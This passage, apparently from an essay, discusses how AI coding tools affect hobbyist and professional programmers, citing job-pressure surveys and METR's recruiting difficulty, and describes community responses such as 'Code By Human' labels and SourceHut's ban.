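An obvious reply to Burnout is that nobody has to use AI for a hobby, and for the making itself this is largely true. A person can still write a text editor by hand, and the experiments suggest they would learn more that way. After a year of trying, Schneider concluded that he can more or less ignore AI for most of what he values in life and work.

Professional programmers have less choice about using AI than hobbyists do. Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reports that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use it. Many hobbyists also program for a living, and after supervising agents all day they might want to write code by hand in the evening, or might have lost the habit. Other developers don't want to work without AI, and METR struggled to find any who would do half their tasks unaided,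 even for pay.

Hobbyists who choose not to use AI still feel the effects of other people using it. Public question sites are less active for them too, and their handmade programs and first pull requests compete with generated ones for attention. These are problems for people who like the process as well as for those who only want the result.

Communities can restore some of the choice by setting rules together. Labels such as "Code By Human" and bans such as SourceHut's help people who care about the process find each other. They also require people who value effort to put some into reading, trying and responding to other people's handmade work.
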